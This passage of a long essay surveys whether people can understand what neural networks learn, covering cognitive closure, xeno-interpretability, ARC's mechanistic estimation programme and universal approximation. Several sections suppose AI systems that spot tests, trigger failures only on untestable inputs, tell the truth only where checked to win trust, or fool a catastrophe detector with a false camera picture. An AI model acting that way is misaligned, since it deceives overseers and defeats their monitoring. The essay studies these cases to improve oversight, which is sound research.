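The sequences that require complex predictors are also extremely slow to compute. Legg describes one short program that learns every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. By the hundredth digit this allows about 10³⁰ steps, which covers practically any process that a real system will meet. The program tries every possible program up to a certain length, so it is too slow to be practical. A predictor that has to answer quickly may need to store a great deal of knowledge, which would make it large. This is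 plausible, but Legg did not prove it, and expected the analysis to be much harder once both the sequences and the predictors had limited resources.

Legg's measure also leaves out what a predictor learns from its data. A short training program can produce a very large network, because much of the network's complexity comes from the training data. An overseer worries about the concepts in the trained network, and she can infer little about them from a bound on the complexity of the program that trained it.

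Legg also proved that above some value of n, which he puts on the order of 1,000, nobody working in a given consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the earlier theorem. So an overseer could never prove that a system was this general, though she might still be able to prove that one of its answers was right.

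### Long explanations that people can read in parts

Rao's and Legg's theorems set limits on length, and neither involves people or their concepts. The theorems do not rule out that a network's knowledge, however complex the network is, could divide into parts that people can read one at a time, like the code of the Linux kernel.

These theorems do not guarantee human understanding either, and the division helps only if people can understand each part. If a part depends on a concept that a reader cannot acquire, shortening or splitting that part does not help her. To show that some concepts are alien, a pessimist needs an argument about their content, but these theorems are about size.

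Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to give a stronger argument. Suppose a complete set of readable rules described everything a language model does. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing their knowledge as if–then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist, and that the valuable capabilities are the ones nobody can put into rules.

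But the history of expert systems concerns only the rules that engineers managed to write down. Researchers might extract quite different rules from a network, including some that no specialist has stated, and these might be stronger. Cheng also uses the Chinese story of Cook Ding, a butcher whose skill depends on so many things at once that he could not write it down for an apprentice, who has to learn it through long practice. Many skills do seem to be like this, but the story counts against the pessimist's view because the apprentice does learn. An overseer might likewise acquire a machine concept through practice even if nobody could state it.

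### Cognitive closure

Philosophers discussed the limits of human understanding long before people worried about understanding neural networks. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. He compares humans to rats, which can learn many mazes but not one where the correct turns depend on prime numbers. More training would not help, because a rat cannot form the concept of a prime.

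The philosopher Colin McGinn developed this idea in a 1989 paper on consciousness. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its "concept-forming procedures" cannot lead it to understand that property. McGinn thinks people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He considers it a natural property that a different type of mind might understand. Neural networks form concepts in a very different way from people, so if McGinn is right about human minds, a network could conceivably form concepts that people will never grasp.

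Diana Pérez finds McGinn's arguments inconclusive and points out that they depend heavily on a picture of the mind as a set of specialised modules. Vlerick and Boudry, in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn shows at most that people would have trouble grasping the right answer psychologically, and that people might still arrive at a correct theory. Quantum mechanics is arguably an example, since physicists calculate with it very accurately but hardly anyone finds it intuitive. An overseer with such a theory of a machine concept could make many useful checks without finding the concept intuitive.

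People can also extend their thinking with tools and institutions. *Human intelligence*, an article in The Conversation, compares thinking with the senses, which scientists have extended by building instruments that detect X-rays and ultrasound. Notation extends the mind in a similar way. Nobody can picture a space of 784 dimensions, but a student can easily calculate the distance between two points in it by writing them as lists of numbers. Institutions help too. About a hundred mathematicians took several decades and thousands of pages to classify the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, argue that people can keep combining such aids indefinitely. Anyone who calls a mystery permanent should therefore have to show that no possible combination would bring people closer to solving it.

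This is a good reply to McGinn, who makes a claim about what people can never understand, but it is much less reassuring about oversight. Nobody can survey every possible tool, so nobody could meet the challenge even if some concepts really were out of reach. An overseer needs a tool that exists now, and a concept that takes several lifetimes to learn is no more use to her than one she could never learn. The comparison with the senses also assumes that alien concepts can be converted into something people understand, as X-ray film turns X-rays into something visible, and this is what the pessimist denies. If the tool that can work with the concept is itself an AI system, its users may be no closer to understanding the concept.

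### Xeno-interpretability

These arguments leave the matter open, so it makes sense to look for alien concepts in real networks. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose a way to do it. M is again the set of machine concepts, in this case those of one language model, but H is now only the part of M that people can adequately relate to human concepts. What remains is

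X = M \ H

They call the members of X xeno-representations and the study of them xeno-interpretability. The definition depends on which human concepts are available, so X could include concepts people will learn next year as well as any that are truly alien.

Pierucci and colleagues' formal argument for taking X seriously starts from the internal states a network can be in and counts any set of states as a possible property. There are only as many finite descriptions as whole numbers. If a network has infinitely many possible states, there are more sets of states than that, so some properties have no finite description. The same reasoning applies to the positions of a pendulum, which people understand well. A real network has a finite number of states, so someone could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it, though the lists would be extremely long. Even ten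 numbers that can each be 0 or 1 have 1,024 possible states and about 10³⁰⁸ possible properties. They acknowledge that most such properties are arbitrary and that the model doesn't use them. The argument shows that there are many candidates for xeno-representations, but not that any exist.

If unfamiliar machine concepts exist, it may seem odd that researchers keep finding familiar ones. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe. They answer that researchers have mostly searched with methods that start from human labels or reward results that people can label. This criticism is fair, so a long list of familiar features is weak evidence that unfamiliar ones are rare.

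They propose to start from the network instead, and to look for a structure with three properties. Researchers can find it repeatedly across a defined range of contexts. Changing it affects what the model computes or does. And attempts to say what it means give weak or inconsistent answers, even though the structure itself stays stable. For the causal test, researchers shift the structure's value z by some amount δ and check whether an outcome Y changes:

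P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They should also make changes of the same size in random directions, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. They should find candidates on one set of data and test them on another, because a search through thousands of structures will turn up some striking coincidences.

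These tests could show that a model uses something nobody can yet name, but not that nobody ever will. Pierucci and colleagues admit that a structure with a clear causal role may turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. For example, the internal patterns of the network that learned to add on a clock face might well have passed all three tests before researchers worked out that it was using Fourier transforms. The third test in particular depends on how good the available methods of interpretation are, so a candidate that passes it now could fail once someone invents a better method.

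The examples of such concepts proposed so far are imaginary. One, the "echoid", is peculiar but easy to describe: it makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a certain spelling feature. Another makes a model treat several apparently unrelated internal states as interchangeable, although nobody can work out what they have in common. Pierucci and colleagues think such representations may be especially likely to develop among AI systems trained to cooperate. They cite experiments in which agents that had learned to communicate in human language drifted away from it once training rewarded only their success at a task.

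People who hold this view do not want to declare anything permanently unknowable. Researchers would first learn to locate a representation, then measure its effects, map its relations to others, and translate as much of it as they could. If they failed for years to translate one representation while the same methods worked on its neighbours, that would be reasonable evidence that it was alien. In the meantime, an overseer could use the earlier steps, for example to notice that an unnamed representation becomes active whenever the system is about to do something harmful.

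## The view that an algorithm, not a person, should hold the explanation

Optimists and pessimists disagree about how much of a network a person could come to understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation where Paul Christiano works, would rather not depend on who is right. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) argues that networks in general contain mathematical structure too complex for any person to understand fully. ARC therefore wants to write the explanation of a network in a formal language. The explanation might be as long as the network and just as unreadable, but people would not need to read it. An algorithm would use it to answer questions about the network's behaviour.

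An overseer could ask such an algorithm how often a system would do something catastrophic and get back a number. She would not learn the system's concepts or receive an argument she could follow. But if she could rely on the number, she might need neither, and it would matter much less whether the concepts were alien.

### Failures too rare to observe

The usual way to estimate how often a system fails is to run it on many random inputs and count the failures. This works badly when failures are rare or when the system can recognise a test. The Alignment Research Center warns in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that a highly intelligent system may not fall for situations that testers set up to tempt it. In the worst case, testers can't produce the input that triggers the failure. For example, a system might misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of one enormous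 number, which the testers can't calculate.

ARC gives a simple example of how knowledge of a network's structure could help. Suppose a second program, the catastrophe detector, examines each of the system's outputs and labels it catastrophic or not. Researchers look inside the detector and find that it raises the alarm only when three conditions hold at once. They also work out, from the structure of the system, that the three conditions are independent. If each has a chance of one in a million, the chance of a catastrophe is

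10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Sampling alone would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see this happen once, which would take about 30 million years at a thousand runs a second. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition separately with about a million runs, or three million in all, which would take 50 minutes at the same speed.

The estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An explanation therefore has to capture how the parts of a network depend on each other. A person can do this for three conditions, but ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far more complicated.

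### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that an algorithm with a good explanation can always do at least as well as random sampling in the same amount of time. This conjecture is called the matching sampling principle, and ARC's first version of it has three parts.

The formal setup has three parts. The first is a network M with parameters θ, which gives the output M(x) for a random input x. (For the overseer's question, the system and the catastrophe detector together count as one network, which outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability of a catastrophe.) The second is the explanation π, a string of symbols that may be about as long as θ. The third is the estimator G, an algorithm that takes θ, π and a tolerance ε and returns an estimate of the network's average output. Each network has its own explanation, but a single estimator must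 work for all networks of the same design.

The tolerance sets both the time limit and the required accuracy. The estimator may run for about as long as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows the time of 10,000 runs. Its error must satisfy

(G(θ, π, ε) − average of M)² ≤ ε² × variance of M

The right-hand side is the squared error that someone could expect from averaging 1/ε² random runs.

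The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce its answer from the structure of the network, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose an uninformative explanation suggests an average of 0, and the estimator then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because the tests change its estimate only for those hundred inputs and leave the rest at 0. If the network really does output 1 every time, ARC believes a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can return 1.

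ARC thinks so cautious a method could keep up with sampling because a pattern too large to be chance must have a cause, which an explanation can describe. Suppose a circuit takes 100 random bits as input, and a rough calculation suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling would reveal the gap after about 10,000 runs. The gap might exist because parts of the circuit share inputs. For example, the formula (a and b) and (b and c) is true for one in eight random inputs, but treating the two brackets as independent gives one in sixteen. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation would then be that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator would try all 1,024 combinations.

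This first version of the principle fails because the explanation, π, could simply contain the average output. The estimator would then meet the limits on time and error by copying out that number, even though π explained nothing.

ARC's repair gives the network a second input, c, called the context. The estimator now has to estimate the average over x for a context drawn at random:

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x)

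The explanation π has to be ready before anyone draws the context c. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, far too many for π to list an answer for each, so π has to contain information that helps across contexts. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts, because a context could encode an extremely complicated program, and an explanation written without knowledge of c could not help with every such program.

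An estimator can satisfy even the repaired principle while ignoring rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a lock that opens on a single combination. Estimating that a random combination has zero chance of opening it gives a tiny squared error and takes no work. Similarly, if an AI system has a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe on each run, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁴, while sampling a million random runs has an expected squared error of 10⁻¹³. An estimator given as much time as a million runs could therefore satisfy the principle by returning zero. But if that system answered a billion requests a day, it would cause about a hundred catastrophes daily.

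ARC hopes for much more than the inequality requires. It expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would have to exploit structure, and would therefore far outperform sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. This is plausible, but so far most of the evidence comes from untrained networks.

### Random networks and trained ones

The best results concern multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of layered network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. Their method starts with the average of each input number across all inputs, how much it varies, and how the numbers vary together, then calculates how each layer changes these statistics. Higher-order statistics, called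 cumulants, measure how far the numbers depart from a bell curve. Including more of them makes the estimate more accurate on wide networks but takes longer.

For a network of fixed depth with n neurons in each layer, Wu and colleagues proved that the method can reach a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling if n is large and the target accuracy is high enough. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

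They also tested the method on rare events, where the principle guarantees little. Using as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. This is encouraging, because sampling with the same amount of computation would usually produce no such event and so give an estimate of zero, which has a relative error of 100%.

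These methods still have trouble with deep networks. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for programming contests, invited the public to improve on them, and let entrants use sampling too. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in the first phase, on networks 32 layers deep, tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase the organisers halved the depth and made the networks four times wider, to give methods based on cumulants a better chance. When ARC announced the contest, it said it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling. That may still be right, but the first phase did not produce such an algorithm.

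ARC has also tried to prove a stronger claim, that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by at least a modest (logarithmic) factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) conjectured this in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. They found estimators that do so for several problems, such as estimating the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But in December 2026 they reported that an internal OpenAI model had found and proved a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which says only that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling.

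A more basic limitation is that none of these random problems tests the explanation. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) notes that nothing has been learned in a related group of problems, so the estimator needs no explanation and π can be empty. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the programme to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and following a network through training is the inductive step. Hilton expects the inductive step to be much harder.

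Even very small trained networks are difficult to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) collects networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One network with 10 parameters does this for lists of two numbers. The center's researchers divided its possible inputs into a few regions, in each of which the network behaves like a simple linear formula, and calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. For a network with 32 parameters and lists of three numbers, they roughly matched sampling.

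ARC's researchers studied a network with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several of its neurons do, including one that tracks the largest number seen up to the step before last, and used the idea to build a better network by hand, with 99% accuracy. But they could not turn what they had learned into a good estimate of how often the original network is right. ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling on this network. In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026), Hilton was still presenting such tiny networks as a challenge, while large language models have billions of times as many parameters.

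### An overseer amplified by AI help

The idea that something other than one unaided person might hold the explanation predates the matching sampling principle. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger suggests that the loss of readability Olah expected past human ability may occur only because Olah assumes an unaided human overseer. Interpretability might instead level off at a high level or keep improving with an amplified overseer, a person who works with AI assistants or with many copies of herself, as in the tree of people called HCH.

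Christiano proposed a standard, called ascription universality, for how much such an overseer should know. An overseer meets it if she can come to know all the knowledge that an observer could reasonably ascribe to any computation. Suppose a system recommends a new coolant and has worked out internally that the coolant will destroy the ozone layer. An overseer who meets the standard would find this out, while one who doesn't know it may approve the coolant because it makes refrigerators work better.

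She can't rely on the system's record instead. If every claim she has checked was true, the system may always make true claims, or it may make them only where she can check, to win her trust. Her checks fit both possibilities equally well, so she needs to know what is going on inside the system to tell them apart.

The main objection, which a commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raised against the tree of people, is that reverse-engineering a computation may take far more work than running it. If a computation takes N steps, a developer can practically use an overseer who needs a fixed multiple of N, such as 10N, but understanding the computation might take more than any fixed power of N. To understand how an AI theorem-prover with intuitions like Ramanujan's chooses what to try next, the overseer might first need a good theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns how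 to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. She would then have to recognise that the prover uses some approximation to that theory. The prover can run in minutes without anyone having the theory, but developing the theory could take researchers decades, and the overseer can't work out how long from the length of the computation.

The same commenter pointed out that an overseer who understands everything the network does at each step of training is in effect programming it by hand, in a very roundabout way, and might do better to write the program directly. But developers train networks because nobody knows how to write such programs. This suggests that the standard for a universal overseer is very demanding, though it does not prove that one is impossible.

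### Finding the explanation during training

The basic matching sampling principle is only a claim that a good explanation exists, which doesn't help anyone who can't find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that runs alongside it and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. Whenever training builds new structure into the parameters, the explaining algorithm adds a corresponding piece to the explanation, π.

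ARC calls the extra expense an alignment tax. If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the tax is 100%. ARC considers that a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe, but it is a lot of money for a company racing against others. The formal statement also allows any fixed multiple of the training time, so a tax of 100,000% would satisfy it too.

This approach could avoid some of the work of reverse-engineering, because nobody would have to take apart a finished network. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by the researcher Michael Winer, argues that watching the training is necessary. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that, roughly speaking, no feasible study of its code reveals anything beyond what the program does. If a network's parameters were scrambled like this, an overseer who had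 only the finished network could not work out what it had learned. An overseer who had watched the training could have noted each fact as the network learned it, including the fact about the coolant (the example is Winer's). Her estimator could then use everything the network had learned, much as ascription universality requires, though no person would need to know it.

The argument concerns the worst case. Ordinary training is not designed to scramble networks, and researchers have found readable circuits in finished ones. But if Winer is right, an overseer who downloads a network without any record of its training could never be sure of getting a full explanation.

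Nobody yet knows what the explanation should look like. Winer's best guess is that it should be a kind of compression. For example, a short program containing the rules of chess, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines every parameter of the trained AlphaZero network. This program is a very compact description of the network, but it is slow to run because it repeats the whole training. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might consist of this program together with a series of longer programs that run faster.

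ARC has made some progress on a two-layer network in which training adjusts only the second layer. For this network, π holds tables of coefficients, which ARC believes an algorithm could learn during training. In 2025, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to calculate the average output from those tables. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

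### Trusting the estimate and the catastrophe detector

Suppose ARC succeeds, and an estimator gives a system a one in 10¹⁸ chance of causing a catastrophe. The overseer cannot read the explanation or test the figure by sampling. If the explanation were a formal proof, she could at least use a small program to check every step. But a mechanistic estimate rests on assumptions, such as the independence of two quantities, that seem reasonable until someone finds a reason to doubt them.

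The overseer cannot even count on the estimator to catch a false explanation. A training algorithm might try a huge number of random settings and keep one whose average output is unusually high by pure luck. No structure in the network would account for the high average, so the explanation could only be a claim that the network is a lucky one, which the estimator would have to accept. ARC has considered requiring explanations that the estimator can check, but this would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters, which ARC expects to be impractical. ARC argues that checking is unnecessary because a solution to the train-and-explain version would come with a mathematical guarantee of accuracy. However, that guarantee would hold on average over many possible training runs, and the overseer has one particular network. An estimate of zero can also satisfy the guarantee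 when catastrophes are rare.

The overseer could gain some confidence by testing the estimator on events common enough to count by running the network. Wu and colleagues did this for random networks, comparing their estimates with the results of about 17 billion runs. For much rarer events, she would have to assume that the estimator works equally well. She would then be extrapolating from the cases she has checked, which ARC forbids the estimator to do when it analyzes a network. An auditing game like Olah's would help. Researchers would plant rare failures in a network to see whether the estimator detects them, though this would test only the kinds of failure that people think to plant.

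The estimate also depends on what inputs the system will meet. No one can deduce from a network's parameters how often people will ask it for help with homework, so someone has to collect examples. Winer thinks this is acceptable, because training may have shaped the network to fool its overseers, whereas the world that supplies the inputs has not been shaped in that way. (He makes an exception for people who deliberately tamper with the data.)

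The catastrophe detector is a more serious weakness. The estimator can work with alien concepts, but someone still has to specify what counts as a catastrophe, and the estimator calculates only how often the detector will raise the alarm. If the system can produce a catastrophe that the detector classifies as harmless, the estimate may be accurate for alarms but far too low for catastrophes. ARC suggests building the detector from many AI systems that investigate each output carefully, but acknowledges that a system smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. Training the system to lower the estimate could then make the problem worse by rewarding catastrophes that escape detection.

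ARC's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection. It often uses the example of a vault in which cameras watch over a diamond. The cameras normally show a diamond because the diamond is there, but a clever system could steal it and feed the cameras a false picture. ARC would first build cameras good enough that only a deliberate effort could fool them. It would then find an explanation of why the detector normally reports no catastrophe, and flag any case in which the detector gives the same report for a different reason. Writing C for the detector's alarm and A for this second alarm, each equal to 1 when it sounds and 0 otherwise, developers would train the system to reduce

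average of max(C, A)

so that the system gains nothing by fooling the detector if doing so sets off the second alarm.

It is hard to define what makes one reason different from another. A system that faces a new kind of burglar may protect the diamond by a new method, and the second alarm should not sound just because the method is new. Winer says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he cannot say how it would work. Some of his colleagues are more optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it tries to explain why networks perform well.

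## What can be represented and what can be learned efficiently

ARC wants an explanation that no person has to read. Nobody would need one if people could learn whatever a network has learned. Two claims together suggest that they could, given unlimited resources. A large enough neural network can approximate practically any function, and people, according to Deutsch, can understand anything that can be explained. Neither claim shows that an overseer could learn a network's concepts with limited examples, colleagues and time.

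### What universal approximation guarantees

The best-known version of the universal approximation theorem comes from Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer of N neurons. The input x is a list of d numbers, each between 0 and 1. Every neuron takes a weighted sum of these numbers, adds a constant and applies the same function σ. The network's output is a weighted sum of the results:

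G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Cybenko allows any continuous σ that approaches 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very large ones. Take any continuous function f of such lists and any tolerance ε greater than zero. Then some number of neurons N and some choice of weights give

|G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x

Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, proved the same for any σ that is continuous, bounded and not constant, with inputs from any closed and bounded region. This result does not cover ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because ReLU is unbounded, but a later theorem does. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) states that a continuous σ works if and only if it is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because a sum of cubics, for example,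 is at most a cubic, however many neurons contribute to it.

The theorem does not limit the size of the network, since N can be any whole number. It also does not address how much data is needed. The proof starts from a function f whose value is fixed at every point, whereas training starts from a finite set of examples, and infinitely many continuous functions fit any such set. The theorem also gives no reason to think that training will find the right weights. Cybenko's proof does not construct them, because it works by assuming that such networks cannot approximate some continuous function and deriving a contradiction. Hornik writes in his abstract that networks can learn continuous mappings, but the theorem does not involve learning.

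Cybenko says in the paper's summary that the results show only that an approximating network exists, and that he strongly suspects most problems will need "astronomical numbers of terms". He also points out that sums of sines and cosines, and several other families of functions, can approximate any continuous function. A big enough table of values can too. The property is too common to explain why neural networks work so well, let alone to show that a person could learn what the networks have learned.

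The suspicion about size has a simple basis. Suppose f has one input and its slope never exceeds 1. Mukherjee and Talukdar give a construction in which each neuron adds one small jump to the output, so that 100 neurons keep the error below 0.01. With two inputs, the same approach has to cover a square with small cells, and 100 divisions along each side make 10,000 cells. With d inputs and cells of width δ, the number is about

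(1/δ)^d

which reaches 10²⁰ for ten inputs and a width of 0.01. For the cat pictures of 784 pixels, even very coarse cells, half a unit wide, would number 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Smooth functions need fewer neurons, because their values at nearby points reveal more about one another. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) cites a result by Dmitry Yarotsky for functions that can be differentiated n times. A ReLU network can approximate any of them to within ε using a number of weights of the order of

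(1/ε)^(d/n) × log(1/ε)

Dividing 784 by the smoothness makes the exponent smaller, but for a twice-differentiable function of the cat pictures and a tolerance of 0.1, the first factor is still 10³⁹².

Real networks sort pictures with a few million weights or fewer, so the functions they compute must be much simpler than a typical smooth function. Mathematicians have identified some kinds of simplicity that help. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a theorem by Andrew Barron about functions whose rapid oscillations are weak. If B measures the strength of those oscillations and r is the radius of the region of inputs, a network with about m neurons can bring the average squared error down to

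4r²B²/m

The number of inputs no longer appears as an exponent, although B may grow as inputs are added. How hard a function is to represent therefore depends mostly on its structure, and the universal approximation theorem covers even functions with no useful structure.

### Why extra layers can save so much

A function that needs an enormous network with one hidden layer may need only a small one with many layers. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved this using a function shaped like a tent. For numbers between 0 and 1,

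t(x) = 2x if x ≤ ½, and 2(1 − x) if x > ½

Its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has one peak. Applying t to its own output gives a graph with two peaks. As x moves from 0 to ½, t(x) goes from 0 to 1, so t(t(x)) rises to 1 and falls back to 0. The same happens as x moves from ½ to 1 and t(x) goes back from 1 to 0. Each further application doubles the number of peaks, so after thirty applications there are 2²⁹, or about 537 million.

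Three ReLU neurons in two layers can compute one tent, so 90 neurons in 60 layers can compute all thirty applications. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron can add at most one bend to the graph, so the network needs about a billion neurons to produce the billion or so straight segments. Widening a layer adds bends, while stacking layers multiplies them. Telgarsky compares this with polynomials, where adding two never raises the degree above the higher of the two, but feeding one into the other multiplies their degrees.

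The full theorem covers networks of any depth. For every whole number k, Telgarsky describes a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons. Any ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ neurons differs from it by at least 1/64 on average. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 neurons, and a network of 20 layers needs more than a million to bring the average difference below 1/64. A single extra layer can make this kind of difference. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a function of d inputs, depending roughly on the distance from a central point, that a network with two hidden layers can compute at moderate width, while a network with one hidden layer needs a width that grows exponentially with d.

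A concept that is hopeless to teach in one step might be quite easy to teach in layers. Someone who understands one tent-shaped function, and knows that it is applied to its own output until it has been used thirty times, can understand all 537 million peaks of the result in a few minutes. Someone who studies the version with one hidden layer sees a billion bends and no obvious reason for any of them.

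However, the tent function is exceptionally regular. Telgarsky also shows that for a network of any given size, once there are enough points, the network will get at least a quarter of the labels wrong on most random labellings. Extra layers help only when the function has a layered structure to exploit. The theorem is also only about what networks can represent, so it does not imply that training would find the 90-neuron network, or that a person who started from the billion-neuron network would notice the tent function.

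### Whether people are universal explainers

David Deutsch's claim about people raises much the same issue. In the interview *David Deutsch*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. He holds that brains are universal computers, able to simulate any other computer, so their hardware limits thinking only in speed and memory. He argues that people can extend both, because if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think just as fast.

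Deutsch is partly answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that extraterrestrials may understand things as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. On that view, the extraterrestrials have hardware specially adapted to their concepts. Deutsch replies that such hardware can only be another computer. An artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain would do the same job, so a person who lacked such hardware could have it added.

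That leaves software, by which Deutsch means what people have learned and want to learn. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch thinks they could, apart from people with brain defects, though some would first have to absorb much of an unfamiliar culture. He mentioned relatives who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

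Someone could accept all this about hardware and still deny that it helps an overseer. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* provides the basis for this objection. Computer scientists once asked mainly which problems a machine could solve at all. They now mostly ask how the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. Growth like n² is usually manageable, while growth like 2ⁿ soon becomes impractical. The difference is one of quantity, but it is so large that for practical purposes it might as well be one of kind. Aaronson compares it to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

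Aaronson also describes a table that could hold a conversation. Any conversation between two people has some maximum length, so a finite table could list every way it can go, with a suitable reply next to each. A computer, or a person with a universal brain, could then converse by looking up replies. The table would be far too big for the observable universe, but even if the person had room for it, she would follow the program perfectly without any idea why one reply was better than another. The ability to follow any program therefore amounts to very little as a form of understanding.

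Aaronson suggests that much of what people call knowledge is having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591 because they know how to multiply. Few can quickly find the factors of 1,591, even though this involves the same fact, because they do not know a fast way to factor. The same test applies to machine concepts. A chess player who needed a century of calculation to see the point of AlphaZero's retreat Qc1 would not have the concept behind it, even if her calculation was bound to succeed.

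*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, uses this against the argument from universality. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might work out what people are doing, but no such ant has ever existed, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks. Deutsch concedes part of the point. He accepts that people could not solve many cases of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe.

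A defender of Deutsch could reply that his claim is about explanations, and that a good explanation lets people skip most of the computation. Astronomers predict eclipses without tracking every atom in the Moon. This is a fair reply, but it adds a premise, namely that every important machine concept has an explanation short enough for a person to use. The universality of computers does not supply that premise. (As for extending people's memory and speed, an overseer again needs tools that exist now.)

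The objection shows that the argument from universality fails, but not that any particular concept is out of reach. Results about hard problems mostly concern the worst case and exact answers. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that people have found the exact shortest route for one set of 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Many concepts that seem to require an impossible amount of computation may likewise have approximations that require little, or may be among the easy cases. Whether a concept can be learned in practice has to be determined separately for each concept, and it depends a great deal on what help the learner gets.

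### Ten hidden bits among a hundred

A small puzzle shows how much difference help can make. Each example is a string of 100 random bits and a label. Someone has secretly chosen 10 of the 100 positions. The label is the parity of the bits in those positions, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 if an even number are. One label in ten, at random, is wrong. The learner has to work out which positions were chosen.

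A network can represent the rule with just ten neurons. In a construction that Eldan and Shamir describe, the first neuron switches on when at least one of the chosen bits is 1, the second when at least two are, and so on up to ten. The output adds the first neuron, subtracts the second, adds the third and keeps alternating. If three of the chosen bits are 1, the result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

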